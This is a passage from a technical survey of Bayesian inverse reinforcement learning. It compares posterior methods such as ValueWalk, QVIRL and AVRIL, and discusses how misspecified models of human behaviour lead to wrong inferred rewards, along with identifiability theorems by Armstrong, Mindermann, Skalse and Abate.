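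The samples also show relationships between the rewards of different states, which separate estimates for each state would miss. In the 3-by-3 grid, the expert goes to a corner where the episode ends. The corner may have a positive reward, or the expert may be escaping negative rewards elsewhere. The corner's reward is therefore negative only in samples where other rewards are negative too. AVRIL gives each state's reward an independent normal distribution, so it cannot represent this dependence. It also gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle.

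### ValueWalk with continuous states

When the states are continuous, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that predicts Q-values. It computes the implied rewards at a chosen set of states and actions, and evaluates the prior there. If no model of the environment is available, it uses the recorded next state in place of the average over possible next states. This version leaves out the determinant. (Its printed pseudocode also omits γ from the subtraction, although the formula in the text includes it.)

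Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. ValueWalk came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. Its predictions of held-out actions also became more accurate and more certain as it saw more demonstrations. AVRIL's predictions often became less certain with more data, which suggests it had been overconfident at first. In the landing task, AVRIL initially gave the expert's actions an average log probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of about 0.00005, although there were only four possible actions.

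ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on these tasks, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Its networks were also small, with at most two layers of 24 units. Bajgar and colleagues therefore suggest using it partly as a reference for checking faster approximations.

### QVIRL: a Gaussian distribution over Q-values

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined variational inference, which makes AVRIL fast, with uncertainty about the Q-values. In their method, QVIRL, a neural network gives every state-action pair a mean Q-value, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, in which pairs with similar embeddings are strongly correlated.

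The correlations matter because a reward is a difference between Q-values. In the earlier example, Q-values of 10 and 8 implied a reward of 2.8. If each Q-value has a standard deviation of 5, the reward's standard deviation is 6.7 when the Q-values are independent, but 1.1 when their correlation is 0.98. Demonstrations often leave the overall level of the Q-values uncertain while revealing much more about the differences, and a model without correlations could not represent this.

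The subtraction also needs the best Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the maximum is exactly

μ₁F(z) + μ₂F(−z) + s f(z), with z = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of their difference, and F and f are again the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. A similar formula gives the variance. QVIRL treats this maximum as Gaussian, compares it with the next action's Q-value, and continues until it has included all the actions.

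For two independent actions whose Q-values both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56. A simpler approximation uses only the action with the highest mean, and would give 0 here. With γ = 0.9, that would make the inferred reward of the previous action too high by 0.51. The simpler version is accurate when one action is clearly best, and Bajgar and colleagues recommend starting with it for a new implementation.

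Training minimises

−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(q_R ‖ prior),

where q_R is the distribution over rewards implied by the Q-values. The probability P(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values, which QVIRL also approximates with a formula. If A's mean Q-value is 1 above B's and β is 1, the probability of A is 0.73 with no uncertainty. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to 0.63.

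This resembles the standard objective of variational inference, except that QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability over the posterior rather than the average of the log probability. As a result, QVIRL penalises uncertainty about the Q-values less.

On small grids, the program can compute the second term over every state and action. In continuous environments it can only sample them, and then someone has to choose how much weight to give the prior. Bajgar and colleagues recommend including states the expert did not visit, because otherwise the posterior is trained only on states the expert visited.

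### Are the intervals right?

Bajgar and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with a random reward in each state. They gave each method five demonstrations of at most five steps. They had already tuned AVRIL's λ on 10 other grids to bring its posterior as close as possible to ValueWalk's.

| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Average log density of true reward | Expert's action probabilities inside 90% interval |
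|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | 72.7% |

QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's missed it nearly half the time. But this test alone is not very demanding, because the true rewards came from the same distribution that the methods used as their prior. If a method ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior, its intervals would also contain the true reward about 90 per cent of the time.

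The log density is more informative because it is higher when a method gives more probability to the true reward. The prior's log density would be about −2.52, so both ValueWalk and QVIRL learned something, but not much about the average state. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. The simulated expert followed the Boltzmann rule with the same β as the inference, so the test measures how well each method approximates the posterior when the assumptions are correct.

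### Cautious policies

Each method then produced one policy that maximised the expected return under its posterior and another that maximised conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst 10 per cent of rewards. This measure reflects how bad those cases are, whereas the value at risk that Brown and Niekum used marks only where they begin.

In the table, a return of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward. The last column uses ValueWalk's posterior to judge every policy.

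| Policy | Return under true reward | Average return under worst 10% of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best for true reward | 100.0 | −4.1 |

Planning for bad cases helped ValueWalk and QVIRL very little. QVIRL's risk-averse policy gained 0.7 in the worst cases, well within the statistical error, and lost 3.9 under the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues think QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than acting at random. Its risk-averse policy did much better, but still fell far short of the other methods.

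The best policy for the true reward did badly in the last column because it went through states whose rewards were still uncertain after the demonstrations. An agent that had seen only those demonstrations would have had no good reason to trust that route.

A smaller example shows how caution changes a decision. An agent knows every reward in a grid except that of one tile on a shortcut to the goal. After one demonstration, the mean reward gives the shortcut a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. If it instead plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's Q-value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

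### From grids to pixels

QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods in the landing task and a motorway driving simulator, and its results varied less between runs. The comparison included AVRIL, IQ-Learn and plain imitation of the expert's actions, and all of these eventually caught up. Training QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games from screen pixels, using 20 demonstrations of each. They describe this as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from raw pixels. Bayesian REX had also used Atari screens, but it learned its features first and then inferred only the final weights, whereas QVIRL trains the whole network together.

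In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 on average and IQ-Learn scored 20.0. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 and IQ-Learn scored 740. These differences are within the statistical error, so QVIRL provided a posterior without a clear loss in performance. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

QVIRL also predicted the expert's held-out actions better than IQ-Learn did, with an average log-likelihood of −2.09 against −12.43 in Pong and −5.19 against −8.99 in Space Invaders. But both games have six actions, so guessing uniformly would score −1.79 per action, better than either method. QVIRL was therefore too confident in some wrong predictions. No reference posterior exists for these games, so the results don't show whether QVIRL's uncertainty about the reward is accurate. The prior also needed considerable design work, including choosing for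 each game how much weight to give similarities in image details, movement and overall layout.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A posterior over Q-values makes it easier to choose where to start the next demonstration. For any starting state, the program can simulate what the expert would do under each sampled set of Q-values. If the samples predict different actions, a real demonstration from that state would be informative.

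Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the expected information gain from a whole trajectory τ as the average of

log P(τ | R) − log P(τ),

where R is a reward sampled from the posterior, τ is a trajectory simulated under that reward, and P(τ) averages over all the sampled rewards. Simulating many trajectories from every starting state is expensive, so they use Bayesian optimisation to concentrate on promising states. This matched the results of the basic method with about half as many simulations.

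An earlier rule instead selected trajectories on which the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It failed on a grid with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random there, and the rule kept selecting it for demonstrations. Expected information gain avoids this because every sampled reward predicts the same random behaviour.

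Bajgar and colleagues also found that a full trajectory was more informative than a single action, but less informative than the same number of actions from separately chosen states. The better choice depends on what is easier for the expert. For a driver, a short session in a simulator may take less effort than labelling dozens of unrelated situations.

Learning the reward and learning a good policy can require different demonstrations. To choose the better of two actions, a program may not need to estimate how much better it is. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a rule for choosing demonstrations based on what they are expected to reveal about the current policy's mistakes. For each state and alternative action, a label indicates whether the policy's choice is at least as good, slightly worse or much worse. The program requests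 the demonstration expected to provide the most information about these labels.

The aim is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as no policy meets this standard, some state has a reasonable chance of containing a costly mistake, and watching the expert there gives at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must eventually reach the standard. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

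4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h is a bound on the initial uncertainty about the labels.

In a test on 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 single-action queries. For this grid, with five actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 9 trillion queries. The bound proves that the basic rule eventually works with a noisy expert, but it is too large to be a useful estimate of how many queries that takes. On smaller grids where every state could be a starting state, the rules for learning the reward and the policy performed about as well as each other and the value-at-risk rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

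Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL's posterior with two of these rules. On small grids, QVIRL learned almost as much from each request as ValueWalk did, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. In the landing task, both rules did much better than choosing starting states at random. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, so on the grids Bajgar and colleagues had to plan separately for each reward sampled from its posterior, which is the computation that inferring values first was meant to avoid.

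Choosing a starting state in an environment cannot resolve an ambiguity that affects no behaviour there. Villin and colleagues have the expert act in different environments, and they tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. When the available environments differed widely in how informative they were, the worst-case loss was 0.126 with active choice and 0.196 when taking the environments in turn. When the environments were about equally different from one another, the losses were 0.029 and 0.032, respectively. The method still needs an optimal policy for each environment it uses, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

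### The next state and the expert

The inversion requires knowing where each action leads. If the dynamics are known, a program can average over all possible next states, but recorded transitions usually give only one next state for each action. Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 9. Subtracting the discounted value of one recorded next state gives an implied reward of 9 or −9. These average to the correct reward of 0, but a prior that favours rewards near 0 gives both a low probability, which makes the correct Q-values less probable in the posterior. The approximation is exact when every action has only one possible result.

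Q-values also belong to a particular environment, so the inversion removes planning from the inference, but not from using the inferred reward somewhere new.

All of QVIRL's tests used discrete actions, which keep the Boltzmann sum and the maximum manageable. Bajgar and colleagues extended ValueWalk to continuous actions by sampling a limited number of them. They expect this to work only when an action has few dimensions, so a robot arm with seven joints would need a better method.

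QVIRL was tested on simulated experts that followed the Boltzmann rule. The inference used each expert's own β, except in one grid test that tried four assumed values per expert. QVIRL's results from pixels cover only two games. AVRIL's intensive-care test used real people's decisions, but AVRIL's posterior was the furthest from correct on the grids. None of these experiments tests whether an accurate posterior over Q-values remains accurate about a person's reward when that person does not choose as the model assumes.

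## From 2017: experiments with wrong assumptions, and repairs

If every candidate reward is wrong, the one that fits best still gets most of the probability. This happened in the earlier experiment where designers had quadratic rewards and the program considered only linear ones.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what statisticians know about this situation. Under standard conditions, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, and it settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the way the data really arise. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the true probability of each action and q is the predicted one. The divergence is zero when they match. The posterior's intervals may no longer contain the right answer as often as they should, and more data generally doesn't help. A wrong prior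 is less serious, because its influence fades as data come in.

The divergence measures only how well a candidate predicts the observed choices, and a candidate that predicts them well can still lead to wrong choices in other situations.

### A cyclist with out-of-date information

Suppose the main road now has a cycle lane that keeps the cyclist out of traffic, but she doesn't know about it. A route-planning program has the new map and assumes she knows about the lane. Her weights are unchanged: −1 per minute, a further −2 per minute in traffic and −0.1 per metre climbed. She believes the main road is worth −33 and the towpath −27, so with β = 0.5 she takes the towpath 95 per cent of the time. If she knew about the lane, the main road would be worth −23 and she would usually take it.

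The program starts with a known penalty for each minute of her journey and three possible penalties for climbing. On its map, the main road takes 20 minutes and climbs 30 metres, while the towpath takes 26 minutes and climbs 10 metres. Based on this map, her only good reason to take the towpath would be a dislike of hills.

| Penalty per metre | Predicted chance of towpath | Divergence from her behaviour | Posterior after ten towpath rides |
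|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true) | 0.12 | 1.84 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.997 |

Now she asks for a route to somewhere new, and there are two options. One takes 10 minutes over a 40-metre hill, and the other takes 25 minutes on the flat. Under her true weights, they are worth −14 and −25. With a penalty of 0.5, they are worth −30 and −25, so the program recommends the flat route. Observing more of her rides to work would only make the program more certain of that penalty.

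The true penalty was among the candidates, but the model was wrong about what she knew, so Bayesian inference gave a wrong estimate of what she wanted.

Other gaps in the model have the same effect. The program may misinterpret an action, such as by treating a swerve around a dog as a preference for the left-hand lane. It may also miss a long-term plan. If she climbs a hill every morning to train for a race, a few weeks of rides will suggest that she enjoys climbing. A candidate that includes the race but gets her rest days wrong may even predict her rides less well than one in which she loves hills, because the likelihood gives every ordinary morning as much weight as race day.

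### A feature the robot doesn't have

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robots whose list of features lacks something the person cares about. The robot infers β along with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had done this in 2011 to allow for demonstrators of unknown skill, but here a low β is a sign that the list may be incomplete. If no candidate reward makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the best remaining explanation is that she acts at random, so the inferred β is near zero. At β = 0, every candidate gives the evidence the same probability, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing false. β has a definite meaning only if the weights have a fixed overall size.

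Their evidence was a push on a moving robot arm. For each push u, the robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose there are two directions, λ is 1, and the only known feature is height above the table. A push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives β = 25. A push of 1 down and 3 sideways gives 0.11, which suggests that the person wanted something other than a lower arm. The robot compares the estimate with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and changes its weights less when the push looks unexplained.

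*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports a later user study in which 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, inferring β led to significantly lower regret than holding it constant. The robot still couldn't learn the missing preference, but the corrections did less damage to the weights that were already right. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well.

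The 2020 paper also applied the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model used efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop as features. The robot compared 19 sets of weights on these features, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

- When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, and the most probable β for all 12 together was about 1. The weights were still right.
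- When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.
- From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. For these the robot inferred, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.

So a low β can reveal an error that nobody listed in advance, provided the error makes behaviour look random. The cyclist's error would lead to a high inferred β, because ten identical rides are what someone who consistently hates hills would produce. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer reward space makes this problem worse, because it is more likely to contain a wrong reward that explains the behaviour. A low β also doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose.

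### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) considers robots that are wrong about which options a person chose from. In its introductory example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and she never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The mistake is in the normalising constant, which includes options the person didn't have or leaves out some that she did.

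They tested it on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. The robot knew the goal's reward but not the weights for lava and each time step. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. Each row below averages 24 trials. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative. The "best option" is the best route in either set.

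| Routes the robot assumes | Person had the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's, and others | No | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so the error often made no difference to the robot's behaviour, but in the last row it occasionally made a large one, with a maximum regret of 24.7. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, though an individual robot can still make the harmful error.

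A small example shows how the worst case arises. A person who dislikes lava can take a route through five lava cells or one through six, and she takes the first. The robot considers two possible rewards per lava cell, −1 and +1, with β = 1. If it knows her actual options, her choice favours −1 by 2.7 to 1. If it instead thinks she could have crossed five, two or no cells, she seems to have chosen the most lava available, and the same choice favours +1 by 160 to 1.

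Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options. If the set includes everything the person could have done, the error in the last row cannot occur. In the example, adding the six-cell route reduces the odds for liking lava from 160 to 45, so the robot is still wrong but less certain. The person can also expose the error by choosing something the robot thought impossible, but if her choice is on the robot's list, the robot sees no sign of the error. Inferring β would not help in this example either, since the choice looks perfectly rational for someone who likes lava.

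### Biases the model leaves out

If a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late, a Boltzmann-rational model treats the delay as random error. It therefore cannot capture the student's underestimate of the work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planning method from data rather than assume a particular bias.

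This needs a further assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward function can explain any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For instance, a perfect planner with one reward behaves like a planner that minimises the opposite reward. Shah and colleagues tested two methods that both assume a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards of 1,000 others. The other starts with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusts the planner and the rewards together, which also assumes that the person is close to optimal.

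They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Six acted without random noise: one was optimal, two overvalued the near future, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann noise added. The table gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns are averages of the published results for individual demonstrators.

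| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Exact planner that assumes no bias | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner did better on average than either standard assumption. However, Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. For an optimal demonstrator, exact planning recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the learned planners about 87 per cent. The averages support their conclusion only for people who make no random slips. For those people, an exact planner with the wrong model of the person beat a learned one. When people also made random slips, the learned planner did better by a wide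 margin.

Of these repairs, a learned planner is the best able to handle biases that nobody has identified, since the network could in principle represent any consistent habit. But this ability depends on the starting assumption. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the version with no known rewards recovered less than 3 per cent of the maximum. The method also produces a single estimate of the reward rather than a posterior, so its output doesn't show when the assumption fails. The experiments used simulated people and gave each method 8,000 demonstrations.

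### What the person believes about the world

The cyclist's mistake was about her environment, and Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address errors of this kind. They infer the expert's reward together with the expert's own beliefs about where each action leads. The prior over these beliefs is

P(beliefs) ∝ exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)),

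where the sum runs over recorded transitions and P̂ is the probability the expert is supposed to give them. A large λ says that the expert understands the environment well, and a λ near zero says almost nothing about it. The method returns the most probable combination of reward and beliefs, though Wei and colleagues say that standard approximations could give the whole posterior.

One experiment used three values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid where an expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. The reward was a set of shares over the 25 cells, with the goal's true share equal to 1. The goal's inferred share was 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. With the smallest λ, the inferred beliefs included diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid doesn't allow. From the expert's actions alone, one cannot tell whether the goal is valuable or the expert overestimates how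 easy it is to reach.

The same trade-off applies to the cyclist. With a small λ, the program could consider that she still expects traffic on the main road, but her rides would fit that explanation and a dislike of hills about equally well. With a large λ, it would rule out the first explanation and infer that she dislikes hills. The modeller has to specify in advance how well the cyclist knows the roads, which is what the program got wrong.

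On simulated running and hopping robots, the method's two versions beat the alternatives in six of nine settings. Wei and colleagues explain that a large λ makes the learner plan against the worst dynamics consistent with the recorded data, which protects it where data are scarce. These tests show that the method works when the learner has incomplete knowledge of the environment, but not that it can recover a person's false belief. The paper leaves biased human demonstrators to future work.

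### Features the teacher neglected

A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. Standard inference takes the varying distances as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that a trajectory with feature counts φ has probability proportional to

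exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ).

If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about wᵢ, and a neglected feature looks the same as an unimportant one.

To find the neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated behaviour from policies that pursue the feature and from policies that ignore it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of neglected features. A language model supplies the prior by judging which features are relevant to the task, because irrelevant features also vary widely. The robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

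A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian and edits it before the robot asks any questions. The edit keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, gives neglected features a flat distribution, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot then picks the questions with the highest expected information gain, which are now mainly about the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to attend to.

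The simulations used two tabletop scenes, each with four relevant features and four distracting objects. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the robot earned 13.0 per cent more reward with the edited prior than with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a scene where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. When the detector wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot threw away good evidence and started from a worse prior.

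Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Merker and colleagues gave the system the true list of neglected features, so the study tests the method only when those features have been correctly identified. They also assigned participants their goals, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people's own preferences.

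This repair works only on features that a person or a language model has already listed, so it cannot flag a missing one. Listed features that never vary are also a problem. If no demonstration passes near a laptop, the constant distance looks like careful control or, at best, gives the detector no information. The detector would therefore miss a feature absent from the training environment, like the lava in inverse reward design.

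### Making the posterior less certain

Statisticians have more general repairs that don't require a theory of what went wrong. The simplest raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) P(D | w)^η.

With a tempered likelihood at η = 0.1, ten observations count as one. Lowering β is different because it also changes what each candidate predicts. Raising the likelihood to the power of 20, as in the process reward model described earlier, is the opposite adjustment.

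In the cyclist example, setting η = 0.1 lowers the posterior probability of the 0.5 penalty after ten rides from 0.997 to 0.59, and raises that of the true penalty to 0.08. The program would then have good reason to ask a question before sending her the long way round. But the evidence still favors the wrong penalty, and after 100 rides, 95 of them on the towpath, its probability is back at 0.99.

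The power therefore has to suit both the amount of data and the size of the error. Jewson describes several ways of choosing it, many of which are meant to match the posterior's width to how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the study. The estimate would vary around the candidate with the closest predictions, so for the cyclist, a well-calibrated interval of this kind would eventually contain 0.5 and exclude 0.1.

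Other repairs replace the log-likelihood with a measure that is less sensitive to surprising observations. Under the ordinary likelihood, a candidate that gives one observed action a probability near zero loses almost all its posterior probability, however well it explains the rest. A less sensitive measure would help if the cyclist had taken a few wrong turns. It would help little with her towpath rides, because they are all misleading in the same way and none stands out.

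Jewson's examples come from problems such as regression and classification, and the review does not discuss reward inference. Bobu and colleagues' method of inferring β is a related repair that was tested on real people. It also weakens the update, but does so more when the candidates explain the behaviour poorly, whereas a fixed power weakens good and bad evidence alike. A fixed power gives some protection against errors that nobody anticipated, including ones that leave β high, but it cannot detect them. It also slows learning when the model is right. With η = 0.1, the person has to provide ten times as much evidence for the same confidence.

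## From 2022: theorems on what a wrong model costs

Every method so far assumes something about how a person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals without any such assumption. They treat an explanation of behaviour as a pair, consisting of a planner and a reward function. The pair fits if the planner turns that reward function into the observed behaviour. For the cyclist who takes the towpath, all of these pairs fit:

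- a perfect planner, with a reward function that penalises traffic;
- an anti-planner that always picks the ride with the lowest return, with the sign of every weight reversed, so that she loves traffic;
- a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs whatever she does, with zero reward everywhere;
- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other.

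The pairs predict the same rides in every environment, so watching her for longer or somewhere new cannot show which pair is correct. But a program that assumed the anti-planner was correct would try to help her by sending her through the heaviest traffic it could find.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. For any pair that fits the cyclist's behaviour, this program can already compute what she does in every situation. Adding an instruction to ignore the reward function gives the planner that merely reproduces her behaviour, and adding two minus signs gives an anti-planner. However complicated she is, these pairs are only a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair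 is probably longer still, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, which isn't needed to reproduce her behaviour. A prior that favours short programs would then favour the wrong pairs.

Modest assumptions about people can help decide between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. In a single choice, the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β and weights w gives the same probabilities as −β with −w, so requiring β to be positive rules out the anti-planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan the same way across tasks and, in one version, that they are close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observing behaviour cannot establish them. Hardly anyone doubts that people pursue what they want more often than they avoid it, but estimating how much the cyclist minds a minute of traffic requires a much more exact model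 of her, and such models are always somewhat wrong.

### When two reward functions count as the same

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which errors in such a model matter. They combine and extend four conference papers from 2023 and 2024. In their framework, a model of the person is a function f that turns a reward function into a policy, but the person follows some other function g. If the person's reward function is R, a learner with unlimited data observes the policy g(R) and returns some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate then ask how different R′ can be from R.

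They use two standards. R and R′ may have the same optimal policies, or they may rank all policies in the same order by expected return. The ranking matters when an agent cannot find the optimal policy and has to choose between imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same ranking in an environment exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
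- *Potential shaping* adds a reward and takes it back later, like the cyclist's refunded bridge charge.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 10 for A and 0 for B is equivalent to 5 for each.

The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person determines her reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Scaling the reward does change her behaviour, because larger rewards make her choices more consistent when β is fixed. The same is true of the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which the person earns a bonus for varied behaviour and so allows for her own later slips. For example, she may take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing one would delay her a lot. The behaviour of a perfectly optimal person reveals far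 less about her reward function, because it is consistent with any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state.

This ambiguity does little harm if the model of the person is correct and the agent uses the learned reward in the environment where it was learned. With the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, the learned reward ranks policies correctly. With the model that assumes optimal behavior, it gives the correct optimal policies but usually not the correct ranking.

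### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate call a model f robust to a person who follows g if three conditions hold. When the person follows g, every reward function the learner might return must be equivalent to the true one. The same must be true if the person follows f instead. Finally, f must allow every policy the person could produce under g. The table lists the errors that meet these conditions when the environment and discount factor are correct and stay the same.

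| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for variety |

The proof for a wrong β uses the fact that doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. If the person's coefficient is β₁ and the learner assumes β₂, the learner infers the true reward function multiplied by β₁/β₂, apart from shaping and redistribution. The inferred reward function therefore ranks policies correctly.

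To prove the converse, Skalse and Abate first show that the model tolerates a person only if her behaviour matches its prediction for some reward function that gives the same ranking as her own. Of the three changes to a reward function that preserve the ranking, only scaling affects Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing β. She must therefore be Boltzmann-rational with a different β.

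If only the optimal policies have to be right, the Boltzmann model tolerates someone who takes the best action 60 per cent of the time and spreads her mistakes over the others in any pattern. But a program that observed her could simply copy her most common action in each state, without inferring a reward. The model doesn't tolerate the cyclist who doesn't know about the new cycle lane, because the ride she takes most often is no longer the best one.

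### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor γ or in the dynamics, however small. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at a midpoint. Suppose we add 950 to the reward for reaching the midpoint and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. With γ = 0.95, the later loss is worth 950 and the two changes cancel, so they cannot be detected from behaviour. With γ = 0.94, the loss is worth only 940, so stopping at the midpoint gains 10. If going straight was originally better by 5, stopping is now better by 5. A smaller error in γ can have the same effect if the reward changes are larger. If γ is 0.9499 instead of 0.94, they would have to be 95,000 and 100,000.

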